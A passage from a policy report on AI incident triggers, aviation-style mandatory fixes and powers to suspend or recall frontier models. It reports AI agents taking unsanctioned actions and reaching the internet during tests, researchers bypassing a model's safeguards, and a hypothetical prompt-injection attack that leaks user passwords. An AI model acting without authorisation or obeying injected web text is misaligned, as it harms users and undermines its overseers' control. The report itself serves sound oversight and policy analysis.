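| Cyber | One attack on critical infrastructure, or one major break-in, with substantial help from the model; for lesser attacks, a clear rise in number | 2 days for infrastructure, otherwise 5 | If the method still works: limit the tool or skill involved |
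| Large-scale manipulation | One campaign that reaches very many people or targets an imminent vote; otherwise a clear rise in linked accounts | 15 days, or 2 just before a vote | Usually not: ban the accounts and limit bulk posting |

Incidents involving biological or chemical weapons have the shortest deadline because a second attempt might succeed. Blocking a few topics for a week would inconvenience some scientists, but most customers would not notice.

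The cyber row has to distinguish between attacks because criminals already use models to write ordinary phishing emails every day, and reopening a certificate for each one would achieve nothing. The row's deadlines match the Code's reporting deadlines, so the developer could send the same initial report to the AI Office and the certifying body.

Most of the danger from manipulation comes from scale. A single misleading post does little harm, but 50,000 coordinated accounts might affect an election. The developer can seldom measure how many people a campaign persuaded, so the review trigger should use things investigators can count, such as accounts, posts and people reached.

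The AISI incident would have met the loss-of-control trigger, and a certifying body would have started its review by 30 July. The body might have removed internet access from Mythos 5 agents running without cyber filters, without restricting ordinary chat products. The police tip would not have met the trigger by itself, but a pattern of similar submissions should start a review.

### Alarms, silence and false reports

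To avoid alarm fatigue from such sensitive triggers, an assessor should group reports by cause and reopen a finished review only for something new. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8% of its runs, and an assessor who opened a full review for each would soon stop taking them seriously. But one model took most of those 19 actions, and they involved a few connected behaviours, so one review could have covered most of them.

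Assessors can also check reports in stages. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, software first looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, about 2%. Claude then examined the flagged transcripts, and the search ended with the same four incidents. For outside reports, one person might spend a day deciding whether each is credible before the assessor assigns a whole team.

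A harder problem is that triggers discourage developers from looking for incidents. Anthropic searched its records, published what it found and got weeks of bad headlines. A rival that never searched would have had nothing to report and would have met every deadline. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This rule is meant to reduce the stigma of reporting, but it doesn't give developers a reason to search.

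A certificate can require regular searches for misuse, with an outsider checking a sample. It can also penalise slow discovery of a near miss more than the near miss itself. The certifying body could test the developer's detection by secretly planting harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. If the developer noticed 15 of 20, its estimated detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. This would be a rough estimate for the kind of harm the requests imitated. The true rate would probably be lower, because real criminals try harder to hide.

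Someone might also file false reports to damage a company. A competitor could invent a conversation in which a model explains how to make a nerve agent, hoping that the certifying body would restrict the model during a product launch. If the model is hosted, the developer can check its records, and an assessor can repeat the request on either a hosted or an open-weight model. If neither finds support for the report, the assessor can close it within a day or two.

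The certifying body should quickly check a report before imposing any restriction, unless the report already includes strong evidence. Any restriction should end after a few days if nobody has confirmed the problem. Anonymous reports should count, because an employee who has seen a dangerous incident may have a lot to lose by being identified. A report made in bad faith can also be true. If a rival spends a month looking for a way to make a model help with a weapon and finds one, the rival's motives are no reason to leave the certificate unchanged.

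## Airworthiness directives and mandatory fixes

An incident review achieves little if the people running the faulty product never receive the fix. When somebody finds a dangerous defect in an aircraft, the aviation regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order specifying which aircraft it covers, what their owners must do and by when. Regulators rely on these directives so heavily that they approve aircraft designs without an expiry date.

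### Three approvals for one aircraft

A type certificate approves a design. In the US, it stays in force until its holder surrenders it or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspends it, revokes it or sets an end date, according to the rule quoted by ARSA (2026), a trade association for American repair stations. The British rule, which comes from EU law, gives type certificates "unlimited duration" as long as the holder complies with the regulations, according to the CAA's *21.A.51 Duration and continued validity*.

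Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate. Under the US federal regulation *§ 21.181 Duration* (eCFR, 2026), a standard certificate remains valid while the aircraft is registered in the United States and its owner maintains it properly. The EU and Britain also require a yearly review. Under the CAA's *M.A.901 Aircraft airworthiness review*, the reviewer examines both the aircraft and its maintenance records.

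| Approval | What it covers | How long it lasts | Rough equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design | No fixed end | A model version with its standard safeguards |
| Airworthiness certificate | One aircraft | While registered and properly maintained | One business's deployed configuration |
| Airworthiness review certificate (EU and Britain) | That aircraft's condition and records | One year | A yearly check that the business has installed every required fix |

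If type certificates expired, a late renewal could stop every aircraft of that design from flying, including those with nothing wrong. Directives let the regulator correct one defect without changing the rest of the approval. Some parts of an aircraft do have a limited life, however. For example, airlines may not fly an airliner beyond the number of flights or hours for which its manufacturer has shown that widespread metal fatigue will not occur.

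Frontier AI has no routine way to make everyone install a fix, which is another reason not to drop expiry dates yet.

### From a defect report to a binding order

The process usually starts with the manufacturer. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) lists 13 kinds of failure that the manufacturer must report, including engine failures, fires caused by faulty equipment and flight-control faults that interfere with normal control. It must also report any defect that could cause one of these failures, even if none has occurred yet. The report is due within 24 hours after the manufacturer determines that a reportable failure has occurred, and a newer version of the rule, quoted by ARSA (2023), keeps this deadline. A manufacturer that is slow to make that determination can therefore still report on time, as a developer can under the EU's Code of Practice.

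Under eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* (2026), the FAA issues a directive when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and thinks the same condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. According to the FAA's *AC 39-10* (2016), the agency can propose a directive and consider comments before making it final, adopt one immediately and take comments afterwards, or issue an emergency directive. The FAA issues several hundred directives in a typical year, and most concern routine maintenance.

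A directive identifies the affected aircraft, often by serial number, and sets out the required inspections, repairs or limits. An owner who has modified the aircraft must still comply. If the modification makes the required repair impossible, the owner must propose another way to deal with the danger. Anyone can propose such an "alternative method of compliance", or a different deadline, but may use it only if the FAA agrees it is safe enough.

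Whoever operates the aircraft is responsible for the fix, and each flight without it is a new violation. *FAR Decoded*, a guide from the flight-training company Angle of Attack, explains that the owner or operator must also log compliance in the maintenance records. A buyer or inspector can then check whether an aircraft has had a particular repair.

### How long a fix can safely take

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a defect affects 400 aircraft that each make 2,000 flights a year, and that it gives each flight a 1 in 4 million chance of a fatal accident. The fleet makes 800,000 flights a year, so the expected number of accidents is 0.2 a year. If owners have 90 days to repair their aircraft and all wait until the deadline, the expected number over those 90 days is about 0.05. It is about half that if repairs proceed at a steady rate.

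The FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, a draft that MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025) dates to March 2025, calculates expected deaths in a similar way:

R = F × U × T × Σ × CP × FIR × EO.

F is how often the defect appears per flight, U the number of flights each aircraft makes per day, T the number of days and Σ the number of aircraft. CP is the chance that the defect leads to an accident, FIR the share of people on board who would die, and EO the number on board. In the example, F × CP is 2.5 in 10 million. If each aircraft carries 150 people and nobody survives, the result is 30 expected deaths a year, or about seven in 90 days.

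The draft's guideline allows at most three expected deaths while owners carry out the fix, or one if the fix is meant to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident. The fleet would reach three expected deaths after about 36 days and one after about 12. A 90-day deadline would be too long, even though it leaves a 95% chance of no accident. Under the draft, these figures are maximums, and owners should complete the fix as soon as reasonably practical.

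A limit on total deaths could let a handful of very dangerous aircraft keep flying, because so few people would be exposed. The draft therefore also says that no airliner should carry passengers if their individual risk of death exceeds one in 100,000 per flight hour.

The result is only as reliable as its inputs. The draft tells engineers to use their best estimate instead of a cautious one, and recommends recalculating with high and low values when they are unsure. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the guidance then in force did not explain how decision-makers should take uncertainty into account. The FAA's *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, the draft policy that accompanies the handbook, also allows the agency to issue a directive before the analysis in some cases.

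### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set MCAS off repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA's first response was quick. By the agency's own account (FAA, 2022), it received an analysis of the flight data on 4 November, assessed the risk the next day and issued an emergency directive on 7 November. The directive told pilots how to respond if the aircraft wrongly pushed its nose down. This interim measure left MCAS in place, and the FAA instructed Boeing to change the software.

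The FAA concluded that an average crew could handle the fault with existing procedures, partly because one crew already had. When the fault occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, the pilots switched off the motor that moved the tail surface and landed safely. But the next crew had the same fault and crashed, so only one of the two crews had managed to handle it in a real flight.

On 3 December, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, FAA staff predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the fleet's 30-year life if Boeing did not fix the software, even with the emergency directive in force. They assumed that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying.

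The estimate of 15 crashes was for a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft, but only a few hundred were in service. If 4,800 aircraft would have 15 crashes in 30 years, then 350 aircraft would have about a 2% chance of one in the seven months before the expected fix. This rough calculation shows how the decision not to ground the aircraft could have seemed tolerable.

That 2% depends almost entirely on the pilots. If half of all crews failed, as in the two real cases, the same calculation gives about one expected crash before July. Even at one in 100, the expected number of deaths would have passed one after about seven weeks, which is the limit in the 2025 draft for preventing a second accident. (The FAA wrote that draft years later, and different guidelines may have applied in 2018.)

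Boeing had evidence that the assumption was too optimistic. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and described the result as catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this test. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387.

On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March, after satellite data and wreckage suggested a link with the earlier 737 MAX crash. According to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*, a later government review attributed the delay to the FAA's wish for more detailed data. During those three days, the burden of proof was on those who wanted to stop the flights.

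#### Which step failed

The FAA learned of the first crash immediately, identified MCAS within days and issued an order. The process failed at the next two steps, when staff estimated how pilots would behave and when managers decided how much risk to accept until the software fix was ready. The interim order reduced the danger only if pilots responded as predicted.

Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the decision to committee staff, saying that pilots are part of the system and that regulators rely on them in many other emergencies. This is true, but the argument is weaker for an emergency that a crew had just failed to handle than for a well-rehearsed one. The later review, by the US transport department's inspector general, found a lack of quantifiable data on human behaviour, according to AVweb. HSToday reports that the review recommended that the FAA document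 how it makes urgent decisions such as groundings and revise its risk handbook, and the FAA agreed.

#### The return to service

The permanent fix took until November 2020, 16 months longer than the FAA had originally expected. Boeing first changed when MCAS switched on and reset, but further testing led to a much broader redesign. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once for each event and cannot push the nose down so far that pilots lose control. The review also found wiring that did not comply with the rules, which Boeing had to change.

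FAA (2020) replaced the 2018 directive and identified the aircraft that needed the work by production line number. Airlines had to install the changes and test both sensors on every aircraft before it carried passengers again, and American airline pilots had to complete special training. Boeing had to make the same changes to new aircraft before they entered service.

### The door plug

When a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX in flight on 5 January 2024, the FAA acted much faster, without waiting to find out why. It later said that it had grounded 171 aircraft within hours and that each would have to pass a thorough inspection before flying again. It approved the inspection method after several weeks of gathering information.

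The FAA also looked for the cause in Boeing's factories. Its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* describes a production audit, a halt to any increase in 737 MAX output, and a 90-day deadline for Boeing to produce a plan to improve quality control. These measures were meant to prevent the same kind of fault in new aircraft, while the inspections covered those already in service.

The two cases differ in how long a fix takes. A mechanic can inspect and tighten a door plug, but inspection could not have made MCAS safe, so a grounding in 2018 would have lasted until Boeing had redesigned the software. Regulators find a short stop easier to order than a long one, which is a reason to design AI models so that an operator can quickly switch off one tool or skill and leave the rest running.

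Even a known hazard with an agreed remedy can take years to fix. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* describes an engine feature on the 737 MAX that can let smoke into the cockpit, a problem that came to light in 2023. The inspector general warned that the work of installing a permanent fix was growing because Boeing kept delivering new aircraft. An order to fix a hazard should therefore also stop the release of new copies that lack the fix.

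### A corrective order for frontier models

A corrective order, a binding instruction to make a specific fix by a deadline, could do for AI models what an airworthiness directive does for aircraft. The proposal below uses the hypothetical example of a coding agent that can be tricked by hidden text on a web page into sending its user's passwords to an attacker.

| Part of the order | Example |
|---|---|
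| Affected systems | Versions 4.1 and 4.2, including customised copies, if they can both browse the web and read stored passwords |
| Immediate step | Within 24 hours, remove the agent's access to passwords; supply no new copies without this change |
| Permanent fix | Within 14 days, install version 4.3 |
| Alternative | Another method, if the certifying body agrees that it blocks the attack equally well |
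| Proof | The software reports its version and permissions, and an assessor tests a sample |
| Check for new faults | Repeat the attack tests and the main safety tests on version 4.3 |
| If the permanent fix is late | Keep passwords off, and remove web browsing too |

The last row is meant to prevent a repeat of what happened with the 737 MAX, where the interim measure continued while everyone waited for the software. It also gives the developer a reason to finish on time.

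#### A register of who runs what

The FAA can identify affected aircraft because each one has a serial number and a registered owner. A similar register for AI would list each business running a certified configuration, along with the model version, tools and permissions it uses. Developers and cloud companies already hold much of this information about their customers. They could keep the register and pass orders on to customers, as long as the certifying body could check how many customers ran each version.

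A developer that hosts a model can update its filters for everyone, but may be unable to change permissions that customers have set in their own software. The order should therefore make the developer responsible for the model and its filters, and customers responsible for the tools they have connected.

Systems missing from the register add to those whose operators don't install the fix. If the register covers 90% of affected systems and operators install the fix on 95% of those, 14.5% of all affected systems remain exposed.

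#### A deadline based on risk

Suppose 2,000 businesses each run a copy of the faulty agent, each copy reads 500 web pages a day, and one page in 10 million leads to a stolen password. That gives 0.1 expected thefts a day. If the certifying body accepts at most 0.3 expected thefts before the fix, it should set a deadline of three days.

According to the FAA's draft, a problem with an aircraft part that fails at a constant rate does not become more urgent merely because time passes. But a flaw that attackers can exploit can become more urgent as news of it spreads. If thefts began at 0.1 a day and doubled daily, the total would reach 0.3 after two days and 12.7 after a week, compared with 0.7 after a week at a constant rate.

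The order might alert attackers to the flaw. The certifying body could first send it privately to the developer and the large cloud companies, then publish the details once they had installed the fix. Small businesses running their own copies of the model would then hear last, so the secrecy should be limited to days rather than months. If criminals are already using the flaw, secrecy protects nobody and the order should be public from the start.

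#### Proof, and a check for new faults

An operator's statement that it has installed a fix is weak evidence. Software can report the version and permissions automatically, which takes less work than getting a mechanic's signature and is less likely to be forgotten. An assessor should still send test attacks to a sample of systems, because some requests may reach an old version that the developer has left running.

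The Lion Air crash also shows why somebody needs to check the fix. The failed sensor was refurbished, and a repair workshop had miscalibrated it by 21 degrees without noticing. The FAA had the repair manual changed to require a final independent check. A retrained model also needs a final independent check.

The order separates the immediate step from the permanent fix because testing takes time. Removing access to passwords is unlikely to create a new danger, so operators can do it at once while the assessor spends the following days testing version 4.3. The developer could then release version 4.3 to 1% of users first and return them to the old, restricted version if something went wrong.

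A business that cannot operate without the password tool could propose an alternative, such as having an employee approve each use. The 737 MAX crashes illustrate the risk of relying on people to respond correctly under pressure, so the business should have to test its employees with planted attacks and show that they notice the bad requests when they are busy.

### Where mandatory fixes break down

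Some weaknesses have no known fix. No developer could obey an order to stop all prompt injections, for example, but an order can require the developer to limit the harm they cause. Boeing's redesign ensured that one faulty sensor could no longer bring down the aircraft, even though sensors can still fail. Similarly, an agent with no access to passwords will not leak them, even if an attacker fools it. If no such limit would be enough, the only remaining option is to stop using the model, which requires stronger legal powers.

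Mandatory fixes are harder to enforce on downloaded copies. A law could treat a hospital or bank that runs an open-weight model as its operator, like the owner of an aircraft, and require it to register and install fixes. Customised copies should remain covered, as modified aircraft are. But while an airline wants its aircraft repaired because a crash would ruin the business, a criminal may want a model because of its fault. Orders to install fixes would protect honest users of open-weight models from accidents and outside attackers, but would do very little about deliberate misuse.

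Finally, a fix may not last. Repairing a cracked wing involves no adversary, but attackers will start looking for a way round a new filter the day it appears. If a filter holds for 30 days on average and each replacement takes five days to reach everyone, users are exposed about 14% of the time even if every operator obeys every order.

Corrective orders for safeguards should require a measured result as well as a particular software version, such as blocking 99% of a fresh set of attacks each month. The certifying body should also count how often it orders a fix for the same weakness. After perhaps three orders in six months, it would be more honest to withdraw the claim that the safeguard works and certify the model only for uses that would be safe without it.

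## Powers to restrict, suspend or recall a model

When a danger has no quick fix, or the developer refuses to install one, someone has to decide whether people may keep using the model. Suspending a voluntary certificate does not take the model off sale, so usually only a government or the developer can switch it off. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline, and in September OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

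### From extra safeguards to recall

The table lists the main measures, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Added safeguards | The developer puts a new filter in front of every copy | The developer publishes a safer version, but users can keep the old one |
| Limits on users or functions | The developer blocks topics, switches off tools or admits only vetted customers | Cloud companies can do this for copies they host; other users can ignore it |
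| Rollback | The developer sends requests to an earlier version | Each user has to reinstall the earlier version |
| Suspension | The developer stops answering requests and halts running agents | Download sites and cloud companies can pause access; other copies keep working |
| Withdrawal | The developer stops supplying the model to new customers | The developer removes the download, but others can repost it |
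| Recall | The developer disables the model for existing customers, including through cloud partners | Every user would have to delete their copies, and nobody could check |

Rolling a model back to an earlier version is often milder than suspending it because customers still have a model to use. However, the earlier version may have weaker safeguards, so someone should check them before moving millions of people back to it.

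A suspension can also cause damage if it interrupts an agent halfway through a task. An agent moving a company's files, for instance, might leave half of them in each place. The developer should decide in advance which tasks an agent may finish and which it must abandon at once.

### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and models. Under Article 79, national authorities handle risky systems, such as a faulty hiring tool. If an authority finds a breach, it must give the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the company does not act, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country.

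The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Office if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can demand documents under Article 91 and test the model under Article 92, with or without an alert.

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are enforceable, because the Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 for not complying. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million. Cornelißen notes that the Commission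 can also fine companies for misleading answers or for refusing access to a model.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request risk reduction only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Oddly, the article sets no such condition for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect strong evidence anyway, since EU measures must be proportionate. The article also sets no time limit on a restriction and does not explain how a model can return to the market.

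Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the European Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where those dialogues are not enough.

Providers also have a right to be heard. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) gives them the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. Under that article, the authority must state its exact grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

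#### The first months of enforcement

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The enforcement team has 38 people, according to an Associated Press report (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). In late August the Office sent its first formal questions to more than 30 companies. Most of the questions concerned safety and copyright, according to an AFP report in The Star (*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

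On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about the recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (AFP, quoted by Cornelißen). By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. Article 2 excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, but the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that reaches the internet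 during a supposedly closed test does not clearly belong to either category.

A recall would also be the wrong remedy for a model that only the developer's staff can use. Even for a public model, the Commission's order would cover only the EU market, so people elsewhere could keep using it.

Companies that sign the Code of Practice also promise, under Measure 4.2, to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, they must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. This could be much faster than a Commission order, but the company decides which risks are acceptable.

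### The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to deny access to both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

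According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

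David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, defended the order. He said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and used export controls only after the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable.

Anthropic called the bypass narrow. It later tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. If those results are right, removing Fable 5 did little to hinder an attacker interested in those flaws. The evidence is Anthropic's own, and a bypass that exposes minor flaws might later expose serious ones. But officials could have tested for that before cutting off a model that, according to Anthropic, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

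The June order also raised doubts about the government's motives. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, when it labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking capabilities. This does not prove that the order was a punishment, but a published standard would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

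#### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, with which it notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein believes this case was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

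Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The legal dispute is about what counts as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's parameters or source code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

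Commerce could argue that access amounts to a release, because a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting large numbers of its answers and training another model on them. It could also argue that the answers themselves count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon. Harvard Law Review finds both arguments weak. A programmer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat sharing the finished program as a deemed export. Commerce's letter also restricted the models themselves, not particular answers.

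The rule that Commerce cited is another weak point. It concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Rozenshtein, however, writing before the letter became public, called the legal authority at least plausible. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The export-control statute exempts most decisions under it from ordinary judicial review, which makes a constitutional challenge more likely. Burnside, a lawyer, expected a due process challenge.

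#### How the models came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow.

Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the testers did think this of the old safeguards, their view is hard to reconcile with the decision to remove the model.

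The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the model had become worse at routine programming and refused basic biology questions. A regulator that measures only how many attacks a new filter stops will miss these problems.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, fast warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments may be useful, but some have little to do with the flaw Amazon reported. Anthropic says they reflect earlier cooperation as well as its own new proposals. Even so, a government that can switch off a company's best product is in a strong position to ask for unrelated favours.

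### Approval before release

Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that asked officials to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* explains that the 30-day window would come before release to "trusted partners", so the public release could be even later. The executive order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

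The scheme soon looked less voluntary. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. No published rule required OpenAI to delay the broad launch, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

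Commentators with quite different politics reached the same conclusion. The centre-left Center for American Progress calls the arrangement licensing in practice, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it involuntary preapproval. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, described it as "opaque, almost vibes-based". The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos, but objects that one president can make such decisions in secret and without standards.

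The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare analysis from that October, points out that outsiders therefore cannot tell which models the framework covers, who may see it, or whether a developer can still share a model with other governments. The last question matters a great deal to Britain's AISI, which depends on early access. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the dangerous test questions secret but publishing a simple measure, such as computing power, so that developers know whether they face a review.

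A mandatory scheme would need a firmer legal basis. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require permits unless an existing or new statute authorized it. The informal version avoids this problem because it imposes no formal requirements, but this also means that a developer has no decision to appeal.

### State, British and Chinese law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on penalties and don't let officials suspend or recall a model. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. From January 2027, New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

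Britain has no recall power designed for frontier models either, and AISI can test a model but cannot order changes. Other regulators have indirect powers. The Information Commissioner can order a company to stop processing personal data, and Ofcom can ask a court to block an online service that breaks the Online Safety Act. Neither power would be well suited to dealing with a model that helps people make weapons.

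China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China. Authorities can order a provider to correct a breach, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The rules also require providers that find illegal content to stop generating it, retrain the model and report the matter. The power to suspend covers political content as well as physical danger, so a suspension would not by itself show that a model was unsafe.

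### When developers stop themselves

A developer can stop a model without proving anything to a court. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August 2026. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

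A 35-second halt is very fast, but it helps only after somebody has noticed a reason to use it. Some of the 2026 incidents took months to come to light, and stopping was rarely the slow part.

A voluntary pause also depends on the company's judgement about when to restart, and the company loses time while its rivals continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

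Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning leading companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. The concern is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford lawyers and testers that a new company cannot, and a waiting period for everyone would help keep the current leaders ahead. But Amodei's proposals are for frontier labs, so they would mostly bind his own company and its largest rivals. Anthropic also continued to support a government power to block unsafe models after such a power had harmed it, although it wanted a clear process set out in law. How much the rules protected the leaders would depend especially on the size of company covered and who wrote the tests.

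### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress proposed a more specific power to stop a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and cut off particular users. The Department of Homeland Security would also consider requiring milder options, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version.

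The department could order a proportionate stop after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a loss of control, interference with a shutdown, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

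The bill would probably not have authorised the June order. Amazon's researchers had shown that somebody could misuse Fable 5, but nobody had died and the model had not escaped anyone's control. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing in a controlled environment, so people would dispute whether that exclusion covers agents that broke out of tests. It also sets no end date for a stop.

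### Designing an interim stop

An interim stop temporarily restricts a model while investigators find out whether a danger is real. It is the hardest of these powers to design because the regulator has to act before the evidence is complete.

#### How much evidence is enough

Suppose a full suspension costs $20 million a day, and a reported jailbreak, if real, would let attackers cause $1 billion of damage a day. (All numbers in this example are invented.) Suspension is worthwhile if the chance that the jailbreak is real exceeds 2%. But if attackers could cause 90% of the damage with other models, suspension would prevent only $100 million a day, and the chance would have to exceed 20%. The dispute over Fable 5 was largely about whether attackers could do much of the same damage with other models.

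A milder measure can change whether a full suspension is worthwhile. Suppose a filter costs $1 million a day in blocked work and prevents 95% of the damage from a jailbreak. Replacing the filter with a full suspension would cost another $19 million a day. If no other model could be used to do the same damage, suspension would prevent at most another $50 million of damage, so it would be worthwhile only if the chance that the jailbreak is real exceeded 38%. If other models could be used to do most of the damage, suspension would prevent at most another $5 million and would not be worthwhile even if the jailbreak were certain to work.

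A regulator should therefore have to explain why a narrower restriction would not be enough. In June, Anthropic could perhaps have sent all cybersecurity requests to an older model while it built the new filter. Full suspension makes more sense if nobody can isolate the dangerous ability, or if the possible harm is so large that stopping 95% of it is not enough.

Regulators also lack a common way to judge jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score jailbreaks on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they enable, and how easy they are to use and to find. The first criterion would have been especially useful in June. Regulators should not leave the scoring to companies whose models are at risk of suspension. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set a more general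 test of whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which gives developers little idea of what would trigger a stop.

#### Time limits and appeals

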